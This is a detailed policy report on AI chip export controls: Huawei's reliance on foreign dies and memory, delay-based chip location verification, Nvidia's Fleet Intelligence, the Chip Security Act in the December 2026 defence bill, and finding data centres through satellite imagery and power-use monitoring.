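The table's categories of Chinese and smuggled chips overlap, because many of Huawei's chips contained foreign parts that it obtained by evading controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million worth of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, from TSMC in 2024 through the company Sophgo. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

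Those 2 million were probably dies, the individual pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, rather than finished processors. Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two dies and the older 910B contains one. ChinaTalk estimates that China had acquired 650,000 of the former and 600,000 of the latter, which together would need

650,000 × 2 + 600,000 = 1.9 million dies.

If the allegation is accurate, TSMC's dies could have supplied almost all of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025. The real share was lower, because some dies were surely defective and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC also made dies for Huawei. Even so, much of China's "domestic" compute came from a factory in Taiwan. Neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk counts that compute as smuggled.

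The memory was largely foreign too. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to run out in 2026. SMIC could make dies for far more Ascends, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, so memory is now the main limit on Huawei's production.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to nearly double in 2026, to 1.5 million Ascend chips, or 880,000 H100e. Half of the 2026 chips use slower memory that China can make in quantity, and only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. An output of 2 million chips in 2026 would be highly optimistic, according to an analysis summarised by TrendForce. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at about 23 million H100e, so Huawei's would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

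### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia's chips

The Chinese government also restricts what its companies buy. The United States allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, but China then limited imports of it. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the much stronger H200 (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that the shipments then stalled while Beijing promoted domestic chips. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

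These limits could increase or reduce smuggling. A company that cannot legally import an H200 has more reason to buy one on the grey market, and demand there appears to have risen when the H20 was unavailable in 2025. But a company under pressure to use Huawei's chips may not want to be seen with Nvidia's, however it got them. Epoch AI found that the return of legal H20 sales seemed to reduce demand for smuggled chips at first, but could not tell whether demand recovered once China blocked the imports. It also thinks the recent disruption of several large smuggling operations may have reduced smuggling.

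## Checking where a chip is by signal delay, and the Chip Security Act

In the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, someone had to go and look to check whether the chips were where they should be. A verifier can check a chip's location remotely if the chip is running and connected to a network. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Nvidia already offers software that works roughly like this, and Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check for exported AI chips through a bill, the Chip Security Act.

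### From a reply time to a distance

The check has four steps:

1. A "landmark" server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that the server has not used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the signature.
3. The server tests the signature against the manufacturer's records, which shows which chip replied.
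4. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, and converts it into a maximum distance.

Signing a challenge in this way is a form of attestation. Nobody can record an old reply and reuse it, because the number is new each time. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes the key as impossible to extract and the signature as impossible to forge. GeoComply sells location technology, so it has an interest in making these claims. The method depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who copied it could answer from somewhere else.

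The distance comes from a short formula:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two is there because the signal travels to the chip and back. Light covers about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds gives

300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km.

Light travels at about two-thirds of that speed in optical fibre, which carries most long-distance internet traffic, so the same reply means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This smaller figure is more useful, but it assumes the signal travels through fibre all the way, while the larger one is true however the signal travels.

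Real replies take longer than the formula's minimum because cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment delays data, and the chip needs time to sign. In fibre, each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance. Engineers quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* therefore suggest adding a security layer to the chip that signs the message and returns it as soon as possible.

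These delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is. A slow reply proves little, because the chip may be nearby on a busy network, but a fast reply can't come from a distant chip. Erich Grunewald, who researches chip smuggling, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer.

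Suppose a chip is meant to be in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and it answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds. Even if the signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip could be at most 300 kilometres from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, or 26 through fibre. The 2-millisecond reply therefore shows that the chip was not in China at that moment.

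### Why one server is often not enough

A single timing puts the chip somewhere inside a circle. If the chip answered the Singapore server in 5 milliseconds, it could be up to 500 kilometres away in fibre, and that circle includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia as well as Singapore. If it also answered a server in Kuala Lumpur within 1 millisecond, it would have to be within 100 kilometres of that city, which rules out Singapore. Each additional server adds a circle, and the chip has to be where they all overlap.

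How many servers a verifier needs depends on what it is trying to establish. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* distinguishes showing that a chip is outside a restricted country, which a single well-placed server can sometimes do, from finding a chip that could be anywhere, which requires servers spread across the world. IAPS leaves several technical problems in the second task open, but thinks the first check is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

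Even the narrow check is difficult near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a 2-millisecond reply to a server there, which allows 200 kilometres in fibre, would not show which side of the border the chip was on. IAPS gives the precision of delay-based methods as anywhere from 10 to 1,000 kilometres. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles is 32 kilometres, and in fibre

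2 × 32 ÷ 200,000 = 0.00032 seconds,

so a hold-up of a third of a millisecond uses up the whole margin. The method can't reliably distinguish between two data centres in the same city.

IAPS tested the idea on Japan and China using real ping data, which record how long messages take to travel between points on the internet. This is a reasonable test of whether network delays can distinguish locations in two countries. It doesn't test whether chips would sign their replies quickly enough, or whether the method would work against someone trying to defeat it.

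### Satellites, phone masts and delay

Satellite positioning is much more precise than timing a reply. According to IAPS, GPS can place a device to within about 3 metres in good conditions. But its signals are too weak to get through the walls of many data centres, and they are cheap to imitate. The device also calculates and reports its own position, so the verifier has to trust whatever signals the device received.

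A second group of methods locates a device using nearby phone masts, Wi-Fi routers and internet addresses. These can be accurate to 50 to 500 metres in cities, but they rely on public systems that weren't designed to resist cheating, and a chip would typically need an antenna. IAPS thinks either kind of method is probably adequate for a company that would lose a great deal if a regulator caught it lying, but it doesn't recommend relying on these methods alone when the holder has a strong reason to cheat.

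Delay checks are harder to fool because the verifier does the timing, and they probably need no new hardware. However, IAPS expects that technically advanced adversaries could manipulate them, and Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location. Part of the difficulty is that the verifier must choose what signal speed to assume. Assuming typical internet speeds gives a smaller circle of possible locations, but the circle is wrong whenever a connection is faster than typical. The speed of light is a safer assumption, but the resulting circle may be too large to be useful near a border.

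A reseller with 200 chips is unlikely to have the skills or money to defeat a well-designed delay check, but a government-backed buyer of 50,000 might. IAPS thinks combining delay checks with a central chip register would make large-scale cheating impractical for most non-state groups.

### Silent chips and unknown users

A chip can respond to a delay check only while it is switched on, connected to the network and running the right software. The check cannot locate a chip in a shipping container, a warehouse or a data centre with no outside connection. IAPS would treat a failure to respond as a reason to investigate, particularly if the chip had responded before.

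Between a fifth and two-fifths of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was probably not yet running, so many chips would not respond for innocent reasons, and flagging every one of them would have been useless. A better rule would set a deadline, perhaps a few months after delivery, for each chip to respond for the first time or for its owner to explain why it hadn't.

Such a rule could have helped investigators in the two cases of alleged diversion. The staged replicas in the Supermicro case could not have signed a challenge, but if the customer had said that the real servers were still in their boxes, the lack of a response would not have proved diversion. The same is true of Megaspeed's missing GPUs. If each chip had had a deadline to respond, that explanation would at least have stopped being acceptable after the deadline, and investigators would have known which chips to ask about.

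A reply also shows a chip's location only at the moment the chip answers. IAPS suggests recording each chip's usual reply time and looking for sudden changes, which could mean someone has moved the chip. A change of network provider at the data centre could have the same effect, so this too would only be a reason to look more closely.

The larger gap for current US policy is that a delay check doesn't show who is using a chip. The chips the Chinese start-up INF Tech used in Indonesia could have passed every check, because they were where they were supposed to be. Since November 2026, the main question about such a data centre has been who its customers are. Location checks are much more useful against the kind of diversion prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case.

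### Nvidia's software

In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia had demonstrated it privately and planned to offer it as an optional update. The software uses the GPU's "confidential computing" features, which protect data during processing and can prove what a chip is running. According to The Decoder, it estimates location from network delay rather than GPS, though Nvidia officially marketed it as a tool for managing large numbers of chips.

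The product is now called Fleet Intelligence and is free for customers to use (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia has gradually made it less optional. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It will also continue to visit customers' sites after shipment.

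Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This is the clearest sign that location software can run on large numbers of real chips, but those GPUs are a small share of what Nvidia has sold. By late 2025 the company had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China, so 100,000 would be about 1.4 per cent of those, and less once later shipments are counted. The announcement gives no figures for how accurately the software locates a chip or how often it gets the country wrong.

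Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that Nvidia supports attestation in the tool only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. That excludes the older Hopper generation, which made up 4 million of the 7 million and, on Epoch AI's assumption, about half of the chips in the Supermicro case. Without attestation, the verifier has much less reason to believe that a location report came from the chip in question.

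Nvidia did not say when neoclouds must comply, which chip generations the requirement covers, what happens to a company that refuses, or whether BIS will see the data outside an audit. For now, Fleet Intelligence lets honest customers show BIS where their chips are. It would catch a dishonest customer only if someone noticed that the customer's chips were missing from the data and had a reason to act.

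In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang (2026) said that Fleet Intelligence would help detect smuggling but that "no company alone" could stop it. He also said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia had checked Megaspeed's sites itself, so his belief is a fair example of why a seller's own checks may not be enough.

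### What the checks would cost

IAPS estimates that a software-only system for the narrow task would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. $1 million is the price of about 27 Blackwell chips at $37,000 each, or $10 per chip when spread over the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers.

The estimate seems plausible for the servers and software, since a ping uses very little data and the servers can be ordinary machines in existing data centres. It is a poor guide to the cost of enforcement, because somebody has to find out why each chip didn't respond or appeared to be in the wrong place. If 1 per cent of a million exported chips failed to respond in a given month for innocent reasons, BIS would have 10,000 chips to investigate. Many would be in the same few buildings, which would make the job easier, but BIS already struggles to carry out its existing checks.

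CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers compared delay checks with physical inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, each with its own cost and expected number of diverted chips detected. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them, according to an interview with one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, by Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

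All 10 million scenarios come from the same model and would share any mistake in its structure, so their number makes the result sound stronger than it is. The ranking is still easy to believe, because the hundredth visit costs about as much as the first, while a server that has checked one chip can check the next for almost nothing. That advantage would shrink if smugglers kept their chips offline.

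### CSET's recommendations

CSET's researchers reviewed five kinds of check: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, software for managing inventories, and methods that estimate a chip's position, including GPS and signal delay. They judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In Tavenner, Feldgoise says that only physical inspections and delay checks currently meet all four criteria. The others fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

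CSET therefore recommends a central system of delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up on whatever it flags. A server can check a million chips every day, which inspectors couldn't do, but it takes an inspector to go into a warehouse and open the boxes. It would also be harder to stage a convincing display for an inspector who arrived with a list of the chips that had stopped responding.

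CSET wants BIS to let each responsible company choose its own method at first, rather than impose this system immediately, so that industry can develop and test different versions. BIS could later require whichever worked best, or leave the choice open. Feldgoise adds that a company's method should meet all four criteria, so in practice companies would at first choose between delay checks and inspections.

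The first of its two proposals about who does the checking is that a single body should be responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be and for reporting when it is somewhere else, even after the chip has changed hands several times. BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties could take this role. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user. If responsibility passes along with it, each of them can say the chip was in the right place when they passed it on.

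CSET also proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would be a significant change from Nvidia's software, which measures the delay to Nvidia's own servers. The case for it is good, because a company that ran its own location checks could put its staff under the kind of pressure that Supermicro's compliance staff allegedly faced.

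The researchers are less enthusiastic about location checks than many people who cite their work. They conclude that delay checks would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but that "significant shortcomings" limit the benefit and have received too little attention. These shortcomings include limited accuracy and the inability to show who is using a chip. Feldgoise says that the added cost would deter some smugglers, but that nobody can know how many.

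That judgement seems right. A list of 5,000 chips that stopped responding in the same week would give BIS a far better starting point than the press reports and tips it often depends on now, but BIS would still need someone in Malaysia or Indonesia to check in person.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bipartisan Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS, the bill would require "chip security mechanisms" on exported AI chips and the computers containing them (classes 3A090 and 4A090). Exporters would also have to report any credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

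Lawmakers have since loosened the bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, a mechanism can be software, firmware (the basic code built into a device), hardware or a physical measure. The Commerce Department would choose among about four options, including delay checks and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination, and one would be enough.

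Under this text, a chip might never have to respond to a challenge. If the department chose inventories, an exporter could comply by having someone count servers once a year, as auditors did in the Supermicro case. CSET found that only physical inspections and delay checks meet its four criteria, so the Act's practical value depends heavily on which mechanism the department picks and how strictly it defines that mechanism.

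Rehman, who has no legal background, makes the good point that the word "periodic" doesn't require inspections to be unannounced, and advance notice gives the holder time to prepare. Rehman compares this with nuclear inspections, where surprise is a basic part of the method. The department could fix this in its rules without any change to the bill.

The committee's text gives the department up to one year after the Act becomes law to impose the requirement, longer than in the original bill. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. This last condition protects companies from having to invent something new, but it could also tie the rule to the technology of 2026, and it gives opponents of a particular mechanism grounds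 to argue that it was not feasible on that date.

The bill would bar the government from requiring a kill switch, a feature for disabling a chip remotely. IAPS had discussed a milder measure, "region locking", in which a chip stops working or slows down if nobody can confirm its location. Without such features, the bill would provide a way to verify where chips are, and investigators and courts would decide what to do about a misplaced chip.

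The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it to another country or transfers it within one. It would not cover chips that are already in foreign data centres and stay there, or chips already smuggled into China. This gap would close fairly quickly because sales have grown so fast. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled in the year after the rule took effect, about half of all chips would be newer than the rule, although many of those would be in the United States and never need to comply.

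### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, gives a different account of Nvidia's view, though as a co-sponsor of the bill he is not a neutral source. He told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

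Nvidia's actions since then support him. Less than three weeks after the article, the company announced that it would require non-US neoclouds to use a tool that verifies "the identity and location" of its products. It would be difficult for Nvidia to require this while claiming that the technology doesn't work. The association's description of it as "untested" was fair in March, but is harder to defend now that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

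The two sides may mean different things by "feasible". Foster's account is about whether Nvidia can make a chip report its location, which it clearly can. The neocloud requirement doesn't show whether that report would be reliable if the chip's holder tried to falsify it. The association's doubts about reliability are reasonable until someone independent seriously tries to defeat location checks and publishes the result. Those doubts are a weak argument for doing nothing, but they do support testing the method before relying on it.

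Opponents have also compared the Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government scheme to give officials access to encrypted communications. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the Clipper Chip was a classified programme designed to read private messages, whereas location software could not see a chip's data or monitor what it was running. A delay check indeed needs only a random number, a signature and a clock. The loss of privacy is small for a company that has already told its supplier where its data centre is, and larger for one that prefers to keep its sites secret.

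The Action Fund responds to the objection that location checks would create new security weaknesses by saying that the checks would use attestation already built into modern GPUs. This is a good answer for the hardware, but the software that responds to challenges and the servers that send them would still be new, and an attacker might look for flaws in either. A company that runs its most sensitive machines with no outside connection would have to add one or use a different mechanism, which is a reasonable argument for keeping inspections as an alternative.

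The Action Fund also stresses that companies would run the whole process and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. This may reassure people who fear government surveillance, but it is close to the arrangement CSET warns against. A company would decide when a suspicion had become a confirmed diversion, and it might have to report one of its largest sales. CSET's third party would be a better compromise, because it could keep companies' data from the government without leaving the seller in charge of the results.

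### The defence bill of December 2026

The Chip Security Act did not advance on its own. Its supporters tried to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. This year's bill met more opposition than most. The House passed its first version in July by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), and Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before. The dispute was mainly about the war in Iran.

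Support for the chip measures grew in the autumn. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, link this to revelations about an affair between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive. US officials have accused the executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, the day Huang testified.

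Five days later, House Republicans released the negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which runs to more than 4,000 pages. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists its three chip bills as the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that the package also covers chipmaking equipment but exempts foreign companies' existing factories in China, including those of Samsung and SK Hynix.

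The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow. Techkoll cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was expected to pass the new export controls within days. The president would then have to sign them.

If the final law keeps the committee's one-year limit and takes effect in December 2026, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026. If Nvidia produces at least as much in 2027, it could sell more computing power before the deadline than the world had at the end of 2025. None of the chips it exported in that time would need a security mechanism unless the department acted early.

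## Finding data centres from outside: satellite images, power use and public records

A location check works only if the chip responds, and the Chip Security Act would not cover chips already installed abroad. Outsiders can also look for the data centre itself. A large cluster uses a lot of electricity and needs to remove the heat its chips produce, usually with cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Searching from outside is therefore one of the few ways to find an undeclared data centre. It works well for the largest sites, but satellite images are much less useful for sites below about 10 megawatts.

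### From a news report to a building

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub is a public dataset of large AI sites. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the search for a site usually starts with a company announcement, a news story, another database or a social media post. For example, Epoch AI learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. Epoch AI's researchers knew only the county, so they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

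In satellite images, three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units with fans on top sit beside the building or on its roof, backup generators stand in rows along its walls, and a substation connects it to the grid. Permits add details that images can't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number and size of the generators and sometimes includes blueprints and the owner's name. Companies often buy enough backup power for the whole site, but at the largest AI data centres they increasingly buy less, so estimating a site's power capacity from its generators can give too low a figure.

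*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used aerial images to confirm data centres' listed addresses. It warns that an address may belong to another building on the campus and that new sites may not appear in the images yet.

Images can also be used to check what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 its builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel was still only nearing completion in August. At xAI's first Memphis site, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for 15.

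In both cases the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images much better for monitoring a known site than for finding a new one, because data centres can look too ordinary to identify from above.

### Eight buildings in Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, shows how analysts turn this evidence into an estimate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing to May 2024. An image from 26 September 2025 showed a finished Building 1 with cars parked in neat rows, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Four days later, Crusoe, the campus's developer, announced that the first phase was live. Epoch AI counts Building 1 as fully running from about the date of the image.

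Six sources, including cooling equipment, chip counts and reported power, put the total power of each building at between 139 and 190 megawatts. Epoch AI settled on 147. About 103 megawatts of that goes to the computing equipment ("IT power"), and the rest covers cooling and losses. The group thinks Building 1 holds about 50,000 Blackwell chips. With the figures for Blackwells used earlier for OpenAI, that gives

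50,000 × 2,090 watts ≈ 105 megawatts

50,000 × 2.53 ≈ 127,000 H100e.

The power is close to the 103 megawatts reported for the building. All eight buildings total 824 megawatts and about 1.02 million H100e.

Oracle, which owns the chips, said in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts, exactly six times Crusoe's figure of 103 megawatts per building. The match is limited confirmation because the two companies are partners in the project. Independent evidence, such as the count of chillers, gives a less exact answer.

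A finished building may also stand partly empty. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, but a month later Oracle put the operating capacity at 200 megawatts, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI now counts Buildings 7 and 8, which make up a quarter of the campus's estimated computing power, as running since 1 November, but it assumes they took as long to finish as Building 3. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI expected the site to pass 1 gigawatt of total power in July 2026. That takes seven buildings at 147 megawatts each, so by its current count the site passed 1 gigawatt about four months late.

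### From cooling equipment to chips

Most sites have no Oracle to announce their power. For these, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and estimates the capacity of each from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for power supplies and lights, which produce heat too. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the group counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

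That impressive match confirms only the towers' cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 megawatts of IT power for each finished building there, well under half of the cooling capacity in the example. If companies install far more cooling than their servers need, even a perfect count of the towers can lead to an overestimate of the computing inside.

Where another estimate was available, Epoch AI's cooling model gave results between 77 and 118 per cent of it. The group had adjusted the model using the same comparisons, so its broader error estimate is a better guide. By that estimate, the modelled IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the group mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which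 was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though a single building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

The last step, from power to chips, depends on which chips are inside, and a satellite can't see them. Three sites in Epoch AI's data show how much this matters:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
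|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | about 1,240 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | about 790 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | about 480 |

New Carlisle is the largest site by electrical power, but Epoch AI ranks it third by computing power. An analyst who assumed that Horinger used Nvidia's newest chips would have overestimated the site's computing power by a factor of 2.6.

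When a company doesn't disclose its chips, Epoch AI infers them from its own data on chip ownership, which come mostly from sales. The chip count therefore often depends on sales records, even though the power estimate doesn't, and this makes satellite images less useful for checking whether those records are complete.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* examines a site in China. It treats a building as running when coloured streaks in satellite images show that its cooling fans are turning, and it also looks for water vapour above the towers. It takes one building's completion date from a local government notice. Thermal images may soon make it easier to tell whether a building is running. The Federation of American Scientists suggests testing pictures from HotSat-2, a heat-sensing satellite launched in March 2026 that can resolve details 3.5 metres across.

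### How much of the world's compute the data cover

Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026 that Epoch AI had located 15 per cent of the world's AI chips. That figure dates from the launch of Epoch AI's dataset in November 2025, when it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100 equivalents. By 3 December 2026, coverage had reached 46 per cent, according to Epoch AI, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The dataset now covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

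Even at the low end of that range, coverage has doubled in 13 months, which is real progress for a small group working mostly from public sources. But the method is biased because most leads come from announcements and news. The dataset therefore consists largely of sites that were too big to hide or whose owners didn't mind them being noticed.

The missing 54 per cent isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, prioritises the largest, and says that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Many chips at these sites have a known owner, and only about a sixth of the world's stock had no named owner at the end of 2025. However, knowing who owns a chip is little help to an inspector who doesn't know where it is.

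### A classifier that missed four sites

The usual lower limit for satellite detection, 10 megawatts, comes from a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, to recognise data centres from above. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. They don't give the total number of facilities, so it is hard to judge how reliably the classifier finds large ones. A classifier that misses one in eight large facilities would still find all of them about 7 per cent of the time if the sample had 20, but almost never if it had 100.

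Four misses are too few to show that small sites can't be detected. A classifier that finds half of them would still miss all four one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection might start to fail anywhere in that range.

The hit rate doesn't measure how often the classifier mistakes ordinary buildings for data centres. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so if the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, someone would have to check about 59,000.

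The test does support the claim that software can recognise large data centres in images. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on one analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller facilities, but later work has started to treat the limit as settled. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, says that satellites readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts and cites Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite Clymer.

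### Fewer chips, more ordinary buildings

Detection is likely to get harder at about this size for physical reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what smaller and smaller facilities look like from outside, and how many ordinary buildings share their features. The building counts below are calculated by applying their percentages to the 5.9 million.

| Size | Power | Visible cooling | US commercial buildings with similar cooling | Data centres worldwide at or above this power |
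|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rare on a building this small | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3%, or about 180,000 | 1,325–30,000 |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43%, or about 2.5 million | 10,000–30,000 |

A facility with 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling equipment is far larger than a normal building of that size would need. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. That 3 per cent is still well over 100,000 buildings, so analysts have to distinguish a data centre's tall array on the ground from the smaller units on some commercial roofs.

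A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) can use the same chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. One with 100 H100e fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, with outdoor cooling units like those on millions of shops and offices. Sharper satellite images would not help much in telling these sites from ordinary buildings, because the cooling equipment is the same.

The figures for data centres worldwide come from a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, who thought they had probably undercounted. There is no direct estimate for 1,000 H100e, so the range runs between the other two.

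The limit on what can be detected from outside also shifts as chips improve, because heat and power use make a site visible and newer chips do more work per watt. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that work per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100e today could hold about 25,600 in two years and look no different from above.

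### What the electricity meter shows

Power use gives inspectors a second, independent way to search, because a building that looks ordinary may draw far more electricity than its neighbours. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt this works below 10 megawatts. They say a steady load of 100 kilowatts would not stand out among those of millions of mid-size American businesses.

That number is too high, because Parshall estimates from the same government survey of buildings that only about 943,000 US commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, and fewer still can average 100. Parshall looks for much smaller clusters of 16 H100s, which draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, roughly as much as 20 American households.

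The timing of the load narrows the search further. Most businesses use much less power at night, so their average load is about half of their peak. A training cluster runs day and night, so its average load is close to its peak. Parshall found a ratio of average to peak load above 0.9 in only 6 of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts. If the same share applied to all 943,000, about 7,000 buildings would need a visit. That number would be manageable, since the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The estimate is rough because the 796 buildings were not a random sample.

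Utilities can also look for clusters without reading each customer's meter. When a cluster starts up, it adds 26 kilowatts to the load on the local power line. If the line carries about 1 megawatt, ordinary equipment causes bigger jumps during the day, but at night the cluster's jump is seven or eight times the background noise. Subtracting the readings of meters further down the line removes much of the background. In data from the Caltech campus, this made a 26-kilowatt jump stand out even in daytime.

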